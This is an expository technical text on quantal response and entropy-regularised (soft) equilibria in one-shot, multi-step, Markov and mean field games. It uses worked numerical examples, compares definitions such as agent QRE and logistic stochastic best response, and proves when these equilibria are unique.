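In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) assume that players choose according to relative expected utility and expect the others to do the same. A *quantal response function* turns the expected payoffs of a player's actions into choice probabilities. A *quantal response equilibrium* is a strategy profile in which every player's strategy is its quantal response to the strategies of the others. Players therefore have correct beliefs, because they calculate expected payoffs using the probabilities with which the others actually act.

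The response function must be restricted in some way because, as Haile and co-authors showed, random shocks to payoffs can explain any behaviour in any game if the modeller may choose the distribution of the shocks freely. Suppose one option has a payoff of 1 and another has a payoff of 2. If the first receives a shock of +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, the shock averages zero, yet the worse option looks better 90% of the time. In response to this problem, *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) imposes four conditions: every action has positive probability, probabilities change smoothly with payoffs, an action becomes more likely when its payoff rises, and better actions are more likely than worse ones.

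The logit rule satisfies all four conditions. With uᵢ(a, p₋ᵢ) for the expected payoff of player i's action a against the others' strategies, the equilibrium equations are

pᵢ(a) = exp(uᵢ(a, p₋ᵢ)/τ) / Σ exp(uᵢ(b, p₋ᵢ)/τ), for every player i and every action a,

where the sum runs over player i's actions b. When one person chooses alone, the payoffs on the right are known numbers. Here they depend on the other players' probabilities, so all the equations must hold at once, and they rarely have a closed-form solution.

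A logit equilibrium always exists. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous function from a closed, bounded, convex set in finite-dimensional Euclidean space into itself leaves at least one point unchanged. The set of all strategy profiles is closed, bounded and convex because it is a product of probability simplices. Let F(p) be the profile that results when every player gives its logit response to p. Each response is a probability distribution, so F maps the set into itself. F is also continuous, because expected payoffs are sums of products of probabilities and the denominator in the logit formula is never zero. Therefore some profile p\* satisfies F(p\*) = p\*, and this profile is a logit equilibrium. The proof works for any continuous quantal response function, but it does not show how many equilibria there are.

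### The same equilibrium without noise

The logit equilibrium is also an exact Nash equilibrium, though of a different game. Leave the actions as they are and give each player the payoff

vᵢ(p) = uᵢ(p) + τH(pᵢ),

which adds the entropy of the player's own strategy. A profile p\* is a Nash equilibrium of this regularised game if no player can raise vᵢ by changing pᵢ while the others keep to p₋ᵢ\*. With the others' strategies fixed, this is the single-player problem, and the logit response is its only solution. So p\* is a Nash equilibrium of the regularised game exactly when every pᵢ\* is the logit response to p₋ᵢ\*, which is what the equilibrium equations require. The soft equilibrium of a one-shot game and the logit quantal response equilibrium are therefore the same thing.

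Some computational papers, including *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games* (2022) and *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Non-Monotone Games over the Simplex* (2025), define the equilibrium directly from the regularised game. *Learning in nonatomic games, Part I* (2021) sets out the correspondence for a general class of regularisers, not only entropy, with logit choice as the example.

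For two-player zero-sum games, *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) combines the two players' problems into one. Row chooses μ to maximise, and Column chooses ν to minimise,

μᵀQν + τH(μ) − τH(ν),

where Q is the matrix of Row's payoffs. Column's entropy now appears in Row's objective, but Row cannot influence it, so Row's best response stays the same.

### Solving the matching-pennies game

For the game above, the logit equations are

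x = 1 / (1 + exp(−(10y − 1)/τ)),

y = 1 / (1 + exp((2x − 1)/τ)).

Substituting the expression for y into the equation for x leaves one equation in x. Its right-hand side falls as x rises, because Column plays Left less often when Row plays Top more often, so the equation has exactly one solution. At τ = 1 it is x ≈ 0.894 and y ≈ 0.313. When Column plays Left with probability 0.313, Top is better for Row by 2.13, and a logit player then chooses Top with probability 0.894. When Row plays Top with that probability, Right is better for Column by 0.79, and Column chooses Left with probability 0.313.

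| Model | Top | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Nash play with 20% random choices | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Logit responses to the Nash strategies, τ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Logit equilibrium, τ = 1 | 0.894 | 0.313 |

The third row of the table shows what happens if players err according to the logit rule but believe the others play the Nash equilibrium exactly. Under that belief, each player is indifferent and so chooses each action half the time. If Column plays this way, Row would earn 4.5 from Top and 0.5 from Bottom, and would soon have reason to doubt that Column is playing the Nash equilibrium.

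Row's preference for Top is an *own-payoff effect*, a change in a player's behaviour caused by a change in that player's own payoffs. If the 9 were a 1, the game would be symmetric and each action would have probability 0.5 in both the Nash and the logit equilibrium. Raising the 1 to 9 changes only Column's probabilities in the Nash equilibrium, just as raising the row player's payoff for Stag did in the coordination game.

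In the logit equilibrium, Column cannot react strongly enough to cancel Row's incentive to play Top. Right is never better than Left by more than 1, so at τ = 1 Column plays Left at least 1/(1 + e), or 27%, of the time. Top is then better than Bottom by at least 1.69, so Row chooses Top at least 84% of the time. In the Nash equilibrium, Row plays Top 50% of the time because a perfectly rational Column would stop playing Left as soon as Top became more likely than Bottom.

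In their 2005 paper, Goeree and colleagues prove that the effect holds for every response function that meets their four conditions, not just the logit formula. Suppose that Row's payoff for Top and Left rises. If Column did not play Left less often, Top would become more attractive and Row would play it more. But Column plays Left less often when Row plays Top more, which is a contradiction. Column must therefore play Left less often, and does so only if Row plays Top more often. In this game, the four conditions also confine the probability of Top to between 0.5 and 1 and the probability of Left to between 0.1 and 0.5, which is a fifth of all the possible combinations.

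Both players earn more in the logit equilibrium than in the Nash equilibrium. Row's average payoff is 2.59 instead of 0.9, and Column's is 0.65 instead of 0.5. Column plays Left more often than in the Nash equilibrium, which gives Row more of the valuable matches. Row also plays Top more often, which makes it easier for Column to avoid a match.

### Errors that push play far from the Nash equilibrium

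Noise can shift choices away from the Nash prediction as well as spread them around it. Goeree and colleagues (2018) describe an experiment in which two sellers each name a price between 60 and 160. The seller with the lower price sells one unit. The seller with the higher price must match the lower one and sells only 0.8 of a unit. Each seller gains by slightly undercutting the other, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to charge 60.

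A seller who expects the rival to set a high price some of the time has less reason to undercut, so each seller's high prices make high prices more attractive to the other. Raising the price by 1 earns 1 more if the rival's price is still higher, and loses a fifth of a unit's revenue only if the new price overtakes the rival's. Against a rival who picks a price at random, the best price is 133. With the precision that the researchers had estimated in an experiment on a different game, the logit equilibrium has an average price of 128, and the subjects' average was 121. Uniform trembles around 60 could not produce an average above 110, the midpoint of the price range.

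In the volunteer's dilemma, errors change how group size affects the chance that nobody volunteers. Everyone in a group receives 0.8 if at least one member volunteers, and each volunteer loses 0.2. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, the chance that nobody volunteers rises with group size, from 6% for two people towards 25% for very large groups. Volunteering is never more than 0.2 worse than holding back, so in a logit equilibrium each person volunteers with probability at least 1/(1 + exp(0.2/τ)), and in a large enough group somebody almost certainly volunteers.

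### Four related concepts

*ε-equilibrium.* Every soft equilibrium is also an ε-equilibrium, in which each player comes within ε of their best payoff. The soft response p maximises payoff plus τ times the entropy H(p). Always taking the best action would give zero entropy, so the soft response loses at most τH(p) in payoff. With N actions, this is at most τ log N, or 0.69 in the matching-pennies game at τ = 1. The actual losses there are 0.23 for Row and 0.25 for Column.

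An ε-equilibrium need not be a soft equilibrium. If ε is 0.25, for example, Row may play Top 45% of the time while Column plays Left 12% of the time, even though Top is then Row's better action. In a soft equilibrium, a player never chooses the better action less often than the worse one. The ε-equilibrium limits the total payoff a player loses through errors but doesn't specify which errors the player makes.

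Reinhard Selten's trembling-hand perfection (1975) uses errors to choose among Nash equilibria. Every action must have at least some small probability δ, players allow for this, and an equilibrium is perfect if it is a limit of the resulting equilibria as δ goes to zero. The errors need not depend on how much they reduce the player's payoff. In matching pennies, play stays at 0.5 and 0.1 as long as δ is at most 0.1, because Column can reduce its deliberate use of Left to keep the total at 10%. *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (2026) uses a variant of the logit equilibrium to find perfect equilibria.

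*Smooth Nash Equilibria* (Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues, 2023) introduces an equilibrium concept intended to be easier to compute than the Nash equilibrium. A strategy over n actions is σ-smooth if it gives no action a probability above 1/(σn). In a smooth equilibrium, no player can gain by switching to a smooth strategy. The strong version also requires the players' own strategies to be smooth.

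With three actions and σ = 1/2, the limit on each action's probability is 2/3. If the actions have payoffs of 2, 1 and 0, the best smooth strategy gives them probabilities of 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The worst action again has a likelihood of zero, and the probabilities would be the same if its payoff were −10. Daskalakis and colleagues also prove that no distribution of payoff shocks makes quantal response equilibria coincide with strong smooth equilibria in all games.

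In level-k reasoning, a level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player responds to level 0, a level-2 player responds to level 1, and so on. Each player believes that the others reason exactly one step less, so these beliefs are usually wrong. With exact best responses, the players' choices in the matching-pennies game cycle as the level rises. Row plays Top at level 1, Column plays Right at level 2, Row plays Bottom at level 3, Column plays Left at level 4, and Row plays Top again at level 5.

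With logit responses at τ = 1, the levels approach the soft equilibrium, and Row's probability of Top is 0.982 at level 1, 0.853 at level 3 and 0.909 at level 5. At τ = 0.25 the levels never settle, and Row's higher levels switch between playing Top almost always and almost never, although Row plays Top with probability 0.742 in the soft equilibrium. In *Doing statistical game theory*, Turocy (2016) warns against computing equilibria by repeated responses of this kind. His software instead traces the equilibrium as λ changes.

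### Whether fallible players can hold correct beliefs

Friedman and Mauersberger describe the quantal response equilibrium as allowing mistakes in best responses while keeping the consistency of beliefs that the Nash equilibrium requires. The combination is odd, and in the 2018 paper Goeree and colleagues quote a fellow experimentalist as saying, "I like the QR but not the E." In the matching-pennies game, for example, Row sometimes takes an action worth 0.7 when another is worth 2.8, yet is assumed to know that Column plays Left 31.3% of the time.

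Players are unlikely to reach such beliefs by calculation. Row would have to know Column's payoffs and temperature, work out what Column believes about Row, and solve the equations for both of them. Even with a computer, Turocy thought estimating these equilibria was practical only for games with up to perhaps 100 strategies in total. Someone who could do this mentally would be unlikely to make the errors that the model assumes, such as choosing the worse of two actions.

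The objection is weaker if the randomness comes from private tastes. Every player then maximises exactly, and the variation looks like error only to an observer who cannot see the tastes. But this does not guarantee that players' beliefs are correct. In *Rationalization, Quantal Response Equilibrium, and Robust Action Distributions in Populations*, Liu and Maccheroni (2023) treat each player as a large population whose members have different tastes. They assume that everyone is rational and knows the distribution of tastes, and that both facts are common belief, then ask which action frequencies remain possible.

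One of their examples is the matching-pennies game above, with τ = 0.2. Almost any frequencies remain possible, although the game has only one quantal response equilibrium. At τ = 1, however, the same reasoning leads to the equilibrium. Column must play Left at least 27% of the time whatever it believes, so Row plays Top at least 84% of the time, so Column plays Left at most 33% of the time, and the range keeps narrowing. Noisy players react weakly to their beliefs, so their behaviour is easy to predict without knowing those beliefs. As players become more precise, their behaviour depends more on their beliefs, and the prediction depends more on the assumption that those beliefs are correct.

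The main reply to the objection is that players can learn the frequencies without calculating them. Someone who has played against many Columns has seen Left in roughly 31% of the rounds and need not know why. In *smooth fictitious play*, a formal version of this idea, each player keeps a running average of what the others have done and gives a logit response to it. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023) proves that this process converges to the quantal response equilibrium in zero-sum games on networks. The matching-pennies game is not zero-sum, but the averages still converge to the soft equilibrium, even at temperatures where level-by-level reasoning cycles. Each new round changes the running average only slightly, so the players don't overreact.

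This defence applies only to players with enough relevant experience. Goeree and colleagues accept that the parties to many political and legal conflicts have never faced a similar situation, and that short histories, poor memory or changing conditions can leave learning incomplete. They recommend models of introspection such as level-k for first encounters, learning models while players are adjusting, and equilibrium once behaviour has settled. In a more competitive version of the pricing experiment, where the higher-priced seller sold only 0.2 of a unit, the average price began at 88, close to the level-k predictions, and fell in later rounds. Some misjudgements may also persist despite experience. Goeree and colleagues cite evidence that people underestimate how sophisticated others are, and they describe extended models in which players may hold different beliefs about one another's precision.

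An observer who wrongly assumes that a player's beliefs are correct will misjudge that player's payoffs. Suppose that Column plays Left 31.3% of the time, but Row is new to the game and expects Left half the time. At τ = 1, Row then plays Top with probability 0.982. An observer who knows τ and all the other payoffs, but assumes that Row's beliefs are correct, will conclude that the match on Top and Left is worth about 15 to Row, rather than its true value of 9.

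## Soft equilibria in games played over many steps

The matching-pennies and Stag games end after one move. Drivers in traffic and firms that set prices every month act repeatedly, and each action changes the situation everyone faces next. The soft equilibrium extends to such games by combining the soft Bellman equations for a single agent with the logit equilibrium for a single move. Published definitions differ on whether players value their own future randomness, and this choice changes the predicted behaviour.

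### Markov games

In a *Markov game*, all players choose an action simultaneously in each state. If they choose the joint action a in state s, player i receives a reward rᵢ(s, a), and the game moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A Markov game with one player is a Markov decision process. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) sets out a version in which each player wants to maximise its own expected sum of discounted rewards. We write πᵢ(aᵢ | s) for player i's policy and assume for now that the players randomise independently.

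Once the other players' policies are given, player i faces a Markov decision process in which the others are part of the environment. The soft Bellman equations then apply, with the others' actions averaged out:

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) = E[rᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) + γVᵢ(s′)],

Vᵢ(s) = τ log Σ exp(Qᵢ(s, b)/τ),

πᵢ(aᵢ | s) = exp((Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) − Vᵢ(s))/τ).

The expectation in the first line is over the other players' actions a₋ᵢ, drawn from their policies in state s, and over the next state s′. A soft equilibrium of the Markov game is a profile of policies that satisfies these equations for every player in every state.

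If the game has a last step, one can construct a soft equilibrium by working backwards from it. At the last step, each state is a one-shot game, which has at least one logit equilibrium. The values Vᵢ in that equilibrium become part of the payoffs one step earlier, where each state is again a one-shot game, and so on. If some state has several logit equilibria, the choice between them changes the values and therefore the play at earlier steps.

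Suppose Row can either take a payoff of 2.8 and leave or play the Stag and Hare game with Column. At τ = 1 that game has one soft equilibrium, in which each player chooses Stag with probability 0.941. Averaged over Column's actions, Stag earns Row 2.82 and Hare earns 0.06, so the value of playing is log(e^2.82 + e^0.06), or 2.88. Row therefore plays with probability 0.52. But Row's average payoff from playing is only 2.66, less than the 2.8 from leaving. The remaining 0.23 of the value of playing is the entropy of Row's later choice between Stag and Hare.

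### Whether future randomness is worth anything

McKelvey and Palfrey (1998), in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, extended their model, without this bonus, to games with several moves. They treat a player who moves at several points as several agents with the same payoffs, one for each point, and apply the quantal response equilibrium to all of them. The result is the *agent quantal response equilibrium*, or agent QRE. Each agent knows that later play will be noisy, including later moves by the same player, and values that play at its expected payoff.

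In both models, a player gives action aᵢ a probability proportional to exp(Qᵢ(s, aᵢ)/τ). They differ in the value of reaching a state:

- agent QRE: Vᵢ(s) = Σ πᵢ(b | s) Qᵢ(s, b);
- entropy-regularised game: Vᵢ(s) = Σ πᵢ(b | s) Qᵢ(s, b) + τH(πᵢ(· | s)).

The second expression equals the τ log Σ exp(Qᵢ(s, b)/τ) in the soft Bellman equations.

Agent QRE and the entropy-regularised game can differ even with a single player. Suppose option X pays 1 and ends the game, while option Y pays 0.8 and leads to a second state with two actions, both of which pay 0. Under agent QRE with τ = 1, the second state has value 0, so the player chooses Y with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.2)), or 0.45. In the entropy-regularised game, the second state has value log 2, or 0.69, which raises the value of Y to 1.49 and the probability of choosing it to 0.62. The player then favours the option that pays less because it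 leads to a choice between two actions, even though both have the same payoff.

The bonus outweighs the lost payoff of 0.2 whenever τ is above about 0.29, and it accumulates over successive states. If Y led through five such states in a row, the probability of choosing Y at τ = 1 would rise to 0.96, while under agent QRE it would stay at 0.45. An entropy-regularised player therefore tends to prolong a game that it could end. If every course of action leads to the same future entropy, the bonus cancels and the two models agree.

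Agent QRE and the entropy-regularised game also differ in whether splitting a decision into steps changes the predicted behaviour. Suppose that X, Y and Z all have the same payoff. A player who chooses among all three at once takes each with probability 1/3 in both models. If the player instead first decides whether to take X and, if not, chooses between Y and Z, the probability of X rises to 1/2 under agent QRE. In the entropy-regularised game without discounting it remains 1/3, because the entropies of successive choices add up to the entropy of the combined choice. Under game theorists' *invariance principle*, such inessential rearrangements should not affect play. McKelvey and Palfrey found that agent QRE violates this principle systematically, and that the violations match some of the experimental results of Schotter and co-authors (1994).

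### Errors that look like kindness

In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a pot, which ends the game, or to pass. If Row takes at the first move, Row gets 4 and Column gets 1. Each pass doubles both shares and lets the other player choose whether to take the larger one. Column can take 8 at the second move and leave Row 2, Row can take 16 at the third, and Column can take 32 at the fourth. If Column passes at the fourth move, Row gets 64 and Column gets 16.

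A perfectly rational Column takes at the fourth move, since 32 is more than 16. Row should therefore take at the third, Column at the second, and Row at the first. With errors, this argument breaks down, because a small chance that the other player passes later is worth a lot when the pot is large. At τ = 5, the probabilities of taking are:

| Model | Row, move 1 | Column, move 2 | Row, move 3 | Column, move 4 |
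|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent QRE | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Entropy-regularised game | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.96 |

Under agent QRE, Row passes at the first move about three quarters of the time, even though it cares only about its own payoff. McKelvey and Palfrey reanalysed the data from their 1992 centipede experiment and found that agent QRE could account for behaviour previously attributed to altruism. An observer who assumed exact optimality would take the early passes as evidence that players care about each other's payoffs. The entropy-regularised game predicts even more passing at the first two moves, because a player who passes may get to choose again.

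### Which value suits a fallible demonstrator

Whether the entropy-regularised value is correct depends on where the randomness comes from. Suppose it comes from tastes that vary from moment to moment. A diner who will choose tomorrow between two dishes that are equally good on average is better off than one with a single dish on the menu, because the first diner can pick whichever dish appeals more at the time. If the variations in taste follow a Gumbel distribution with scale τ and mean zero, the expected gain from the second dish is exactly τ log 2, which is the amount the entropy-regularised value adds, so that value is correct in this case.

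If the random terms are misperceptions, the player gains nothing by following them. An accountant who will be tired tomorrow when choosing between two equally good forms doesn't benefit from choosing unpredictably. Agent QRE describes this demonstrator better, provided the accountant foresees being tired.

The cost-of-effort reading leads to yet another value, the average payoff minus the effort of choosing precisely. As in a one-shot choice, this is the entropy-regularised value minus τ log N, where N is the number of actions in that state. At τ = 1, a second state with two actions has these values:

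| Value of the second state | Both actions pay 0 | One pays 1, the other 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff (agent QRE) | 0 | 0.731 |
| Average payoff plus entropy | 0.693 | 1.313 |
| Average payoff minus effort | 0 | 0.620 |

When choosing between X and Y, a player who counts effort behaves as agent QRE predicts, because choosing at random between two equivalent actions takes no effort. In a game of fixed length with the same number of actions in every state, however, τ log N is the same everywhere, so the player behaves exactly as in the entropy-regularised game. A model of drivers who have the same controls at every moment over a fixed period can therefore include future entropy without implying that drivers enjoy being erratic. Including future entropy is harder to defend if a demonstrator's actions determine how many options it will have or how long the game lasts.

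Choosing the wrong model can greatly distort the estimated payoffs. Suppose that the demonstrator chooses Y 45% of the time, as agent QRE predicts, and the observer knows that τ = 1 and that X pays 1. An observer who counts future entropy will conclude that Y pays 0.11 rather than 0.8, because this observer attributes the rest of Y's apparent value to the two later actions.

Papers on inverse reinforcement learning mostly count future entropy, but not consistently. Yu and colleagues define the logit equilibrium of a Markov game by expected return alone, but include entropy in the new equilibrium concept they propose. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Soft-Bellman Equilibrium in Affine Markov Games* that earlier versions of QRE for Markov games don't satisfy the log-sum equation for V. In Chen and colleagues' paper on mean field games, the action values that determine the equilibrium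 policy include future entropy, but a Bellman equation in the appendix leaves it out.

### The other player's entropy

Zero-sum games also raise the question of whether a player's value should depend on how random the opponent is. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the combined objective for one-shot games. This objective subtracts Column's entropy from Row's payoff, which doesn't affect Row's choice in a one-shot game. The paper also extends its framework to Markov games, where Row's action can determine which state Column faces next.

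Suppose Row can end the game with a payoff of 0 or move to a state where only Column acts, with two actions that both give Row 0. If each player counts only its own entropy, Row is indifferent and chooses each option half the time. If the combined objective applies at every step, Column's entropy lowers Row's value of moving on by log 2 at τ = 1, so Row moves on only a third of the time. Two observers who both assumed "entropy-regularised play" could draw different conclusions from the same record of play.

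*Thermal Min-Max Games* (Ichikawa, 2026) models a leader and a follower with separate temperatures. The leader evaluates the follower's noisy reply with a log-sum expression like the one for V. This expression equals the follower's average payoff minus a penalty for departing from a prior distribution, so the leader's calculation also depends on the follower's precision. Ichikawa identifies agent QRE as a special case.

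### Large populations

In a mean field game, a single player is too small to affect the population, which simplifies the problem considerably. Let μₜ(s) be the share of the population in state s at time t. The sequence of these distributions is the *flow*. If everyone follows the policy π, the flow develops according to

μₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ μₜ(s) πₜ(a | s) P(s′ | s, a, μₜ),

where the sum runs over all states s and actions a. An *entropy-regularised mean field equilibrium* differs from the hard one only in what the policy maximises given the flow, which is now a player's expected total reward plus τ times the entropy of its choices.

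Chen and colleagues discuss a game in which everyone starts in the centre and moves left or right. Each player then loses an amount equal to the share of the population on their side, plus 1 if they moved left. If a share x goes left, a player loses 1 + x on the left and 1 − x on the right. In the soft equilibrium, x therefore equals 1/(1 + exp(2x/τ)), so 34% of players go left at τ = 1 and 11% at τ = 0.1. In the hard equilibrium nobody goes left.

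Chen and colleagues give the hard equilibrium as 25% on the left, but this is the share that maximises the population's average reward. At 25%, players on the left lose 1.25 and those on the right lose 0.75, so players on the left would gain by switching. Players in a mean field equilibrium take the flow as given and ignore the crowding they cause for others. The paper's broader conclusion that the extra penalty changes the equilibrium still holds.

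To compute a soft equilibrium, one can start from any flow, find the soft-optimal policy for it, compute the flow that this policy generates, and repeat. This procedure converges if τ is large enough relative to the rewards, which also makes the equilibrium unique. In the left-right game, it converges at τ = 1. At τ = 0.1, the share on the left ends up alternating between almost 0 and almost 50%, although the game has only one soft equilibrium.

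### The soft policy as the nearest feasible one

To obtain the trajectory probabilities that maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning needs, Chen and colleagues compare two distributions over trajectories. One is p₁, the distribution that results when a player follows the policy π in a population with the flow μ:

p₁ = μ₀(s₀) × Π P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, μₜ) × Π πₜ(aₜ | sₜ).

The other, p₂, replaces the policy with a weight that grows exponentially with the total reward R:

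p₂ = μ₀(s₀) × Π P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, μₜ) × exp(R/τ) / Z(μ),

where Z(μ) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Their theorem is that the soft equilibrium minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p₁ to p₂, subject to the constraint that π generates μ. The KL divergence is another name for relative entropy, the average of log(p₁/p₂) over trajectories that follow p₁. It is zero if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise.

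The transition probabilities appear in both distributions, so they cancel in the ratio. What remains is

KL divergence = log Z(μ) − (expected total reward + τ × expected total entropy)/τ.

For a given flow, Z(μ) is constant, so minimising the divergence is the same as maximising the entropy-regularised reward, and the solution is the soft policy. Yu and colleagues had proved a similar result for Markov games, in which each player's policy minimises a KL divergence given how the others act.

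Exponential weighting alone would be too optimistic, as the earlier example of the safe path and the risky shortcut showed. The minimisation avoids this by considering only distributions that some policy can produce. In that example, its solution puts almost all the probability on the safe path, with a divergence of log 1.5, or about 0.41.

If a game has no randomness and all players start in the same state, then for any flow some policy reproduces p₂ exactly. The divergence can therefore reach zero, and among policy-flow pairs that satisfy the constraint, it does so only at soft equilibria. If the environment is random, the smallest possible divergence is usually positive and varies with the flow, so a pair that is not an equilibrium might have a smaller divergence than one that is. The proof in the paper fixes the flow at its equilibrium value and varies only the policy. For random environments,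 it therefore shows only that the equilibrium policy is the best approximation to p₂ given the equilibrium flow, which is weaker than the theorem as stated.

### Other definitions for dynamic games

Researchers have adapted the soft equilibrium to several other kinds of dynamic game. The definitions differ mainly in what a player responds to.

| Definition | Setting | A player responds to | Future entropy |
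|---|---|---|---|
| Agent QRE | Finite games with several moves | The others' policies | Left out |
| Entropy-regularised mean field equilibrium | Very large populations | The population flow | Counted |
| Soft-Bellman equilibrium | Players with separate states | How often the others take each action in each state | Counted |
| Entropic cost equilibrium | Continuous states and actions | The others' policies | Stated both ways |
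| Logistic stochastic best response equilibrium | Markov games with a last step | The others' actual actions | Counted |

The *soft-Bellman equilibrium* of Chen, Yu and colleagues applies to games in which each player moves through its own states and the other players affect only its rewards. The reward for an action is a constant plus a weighted sum of the players' state-action frequencies, which are the discounted numbers of times each player expects to take each action in each state. For example, two delivery firms that use the same bridge would lower each other's rewards in proportion to how often they cross it, even if they never cross at the same time.

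Each player in this model chooses how frequently to take each action in each state, rather than choosing a policy. The expected reward is a complicated function of the policy, because the probability of reaching a later state depends on the product of earlier choice probabilities. The expected reward is linear in the player's own frequencies, or concave if the player's use of an action reduces its own reward. The causal entropy is also concave in these frequencies. Dividing the frequency of an action in a state by the total for that state gives the policy, which satisfies the soft Bellman equations. Concavity lets Chen, Yu and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists and give a condition for it to be unique.

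*Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games* (Mehr, Wang and Schwager, 2021) defines the *entropic cost equilibrium* for continuous actions such as steering angles. The probability density of an action is proportional to exp(−expected cost), averaging over the other players' actions. *MPOGames* (2022) uses the same equilibrium with an adjustable rationality parameter. As in agent QRE, the 2021 definition includes expected later costs in the cost of an action, but not later entropy. Mehr and colleagues also present a theorem that this equilibrium coincides with the Nash equilibrium of a game whose costs include entropy at every step. However, the two can differ, as the choice between X and Y shows. In working backwards from the last step, the proof replaces the regularised value of the future with the entropy-free one.

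The theorem does hold in the class of games that Mehr and colleagues solve exactly, where the next state is a linear function of the current state and actions plus Gaussian noise, and the costs are quadratic. Each player's action follows a normal distribution whose mean depends on the state but whose covariance does not. The entropy of future actions is therefore the same whichever states the players reach, so counting it does not change their behaviour. In such a model, a driver's steering is equally erratic on an empty road and beside a lorry. A sharper penalty for deviations reduces the variance equally in every state.

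### Replies to what the others have just done

The *logistic stochastic best response equilibrium* of Yu and colleagues differs more fundamentally. The survey *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists it beside QRE as a way to explain suboptimal demonstrations. In a one-shot game, the players start with some combination of actions and take turns revising their own. On each turn, a player sees the others' current actions and draws a new action with the logit rule. The equilibrium is the long-run frequencies of the joint actions, which don't depend on the starting point because every action always has positive probability. For a Markov game, Yu and colleagues repeat the construction in every state, working backwards from the last step.

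In QRE, by contrast, players respond to the probabilities of the others' actions, and their own actions are statistically independent. Replies to actual actions make the players' behaviour correlated. The Stag and Hare game at τ = 1 shows how much this matters:

| | Both Stag | Different actions | Both Hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft equilibrium (QRE) | 0.885 | 0.112 | 0.004 |
| Logistic stochastic best response equilibrium | 0.810 | 0.081 | 0.110 |

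Both players receive the same payoff in this game, so each combination of actions has a probability proportional to exp(payoff/τ). Players who see each other choose Hare have a reason to stay with it, so they both choose Hare about thirty times as often as in QRE.

In competitive games, the players' logit replies are generally not the conditional probabilities of any single joint distribution. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this but say the mismatch tends to be small when the replies are learned from a large dataset. For a given payoff matrix it can be large, and the result then depends on who revises last. In the matching-pennies game with the payoff of 9, at τ = 1, the actions match 85% of the time just after Row's turn and 27% just after Column's, compared with 35% in QRE. The long-run frequencies are unique only once the modeller has fixed the order of moves, which can't be inferred from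 a record of simultaneous choices.

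## When the soft equilibrium is unique

Under entropy regularisation, each player always has exactly one soft best response to any given strategies of the others, because entropy is strictly concave, as *Generalized Individual Q-learning for Polymatrix Games with Partial Observations* (2024) notes. But the game has exactly one soft equilibrium only under further conditions. Papers often say that entropy regularisation makes behaviour unique, which can mean either of these claims.

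A soft equilibrium is a fixed point of the logit map, which takes a strategy profile to the players' logit responses to it. This map can have several fixed points. In the Stag and Hare game at τ = 0.25, it has three, in which both players choose Stag with probability 0.028, 0.133 or 0.99999. In each of them, each player's strategy is the only soft best response to the other's.

### Zero-sum games

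In a two-player zero-sum game the soft equilibrium is unique at every positive temperature. Ma (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games*, gives a short proof, which starts by supposing that two profiles p and q are both soft equilibria. Taking logarithms of the logit equations gives

τ log pᵢ(a) = uᵢ(a, p₋ᵢ) − cᵢ and τ log qᵢ(a) = uᵢ(a, q₋ᵢ) − dᵢ,

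where cᵢ and dᵢ are the same for all of player i's actions. Subtract the second equation from the first, multiply by pᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a), and sum over the actions. The constants drop out because both strategies sum to 1. The left side becomes

τ Σ (pᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a))(log pᵢ(a) − log qᵢ(a)) = τ[KL(pᵢ, qᵢ) + KL(qᵢ, pᵢ)],

with the KL divergence taken in both directions. Adding up over the players gives

τ Σᵢ [KL(pᵢ, qᵢ) + KL(qᵢ, pᵢ)] = Σᵢ [uᵢ(p) + uᵢ(q) − uᵢ(pᵢ, q₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(qᵢ, p₋ᵢ)].

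This equation holds in every finite game. In a two-player zero-sum game the right side is zero, because it contains both players' payoffs in each of the profiles (p₁, p₂), (q₁, q₂), (p₁, q₂) and (q₁, p₂), and these cancel within each profile. The divergences on the left are never negative, so they must all be zero, and p and q are the same profile. At τ = 0 the left side is zero for any p and q, which is why a zero-sum game can still have many Nash equilibria.

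With a small change, the proof also covers the matching-pennies game in which one match pays Row 9. Let (x, y) and (x′, y′) be the probabilities of Top and Left in two supposed equilibria. Row's part of the right side is 10(x − x′)(y − y′) and Column's is −2(x − x′)(y − y′). These cancel if we multiply Column's equation by 5 before adding, and the left side is still a sum of non-negative terms. Rescaling one player's equation works in any game with two players and two actions each if one player wants to match the other and the other wants to avoid it.

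### Crowding and monotone games

The proof needs only that the right side is never positive. Games with this property are called *monotone*. Roughly, an action in such a game becomes less attractive as players use it more.

In the left-right game for large populations, a player on the left earns 2x less than one on the right when a share x of the population goes left. If there were two equilibria with shares x and x′, the payoff term would be −2(x − x′)², which is negative unless the shares are equal. The game therefore has one soft equilibrium at every positive temperature, including τ = 0.1, where repeated soft responses never reach it.

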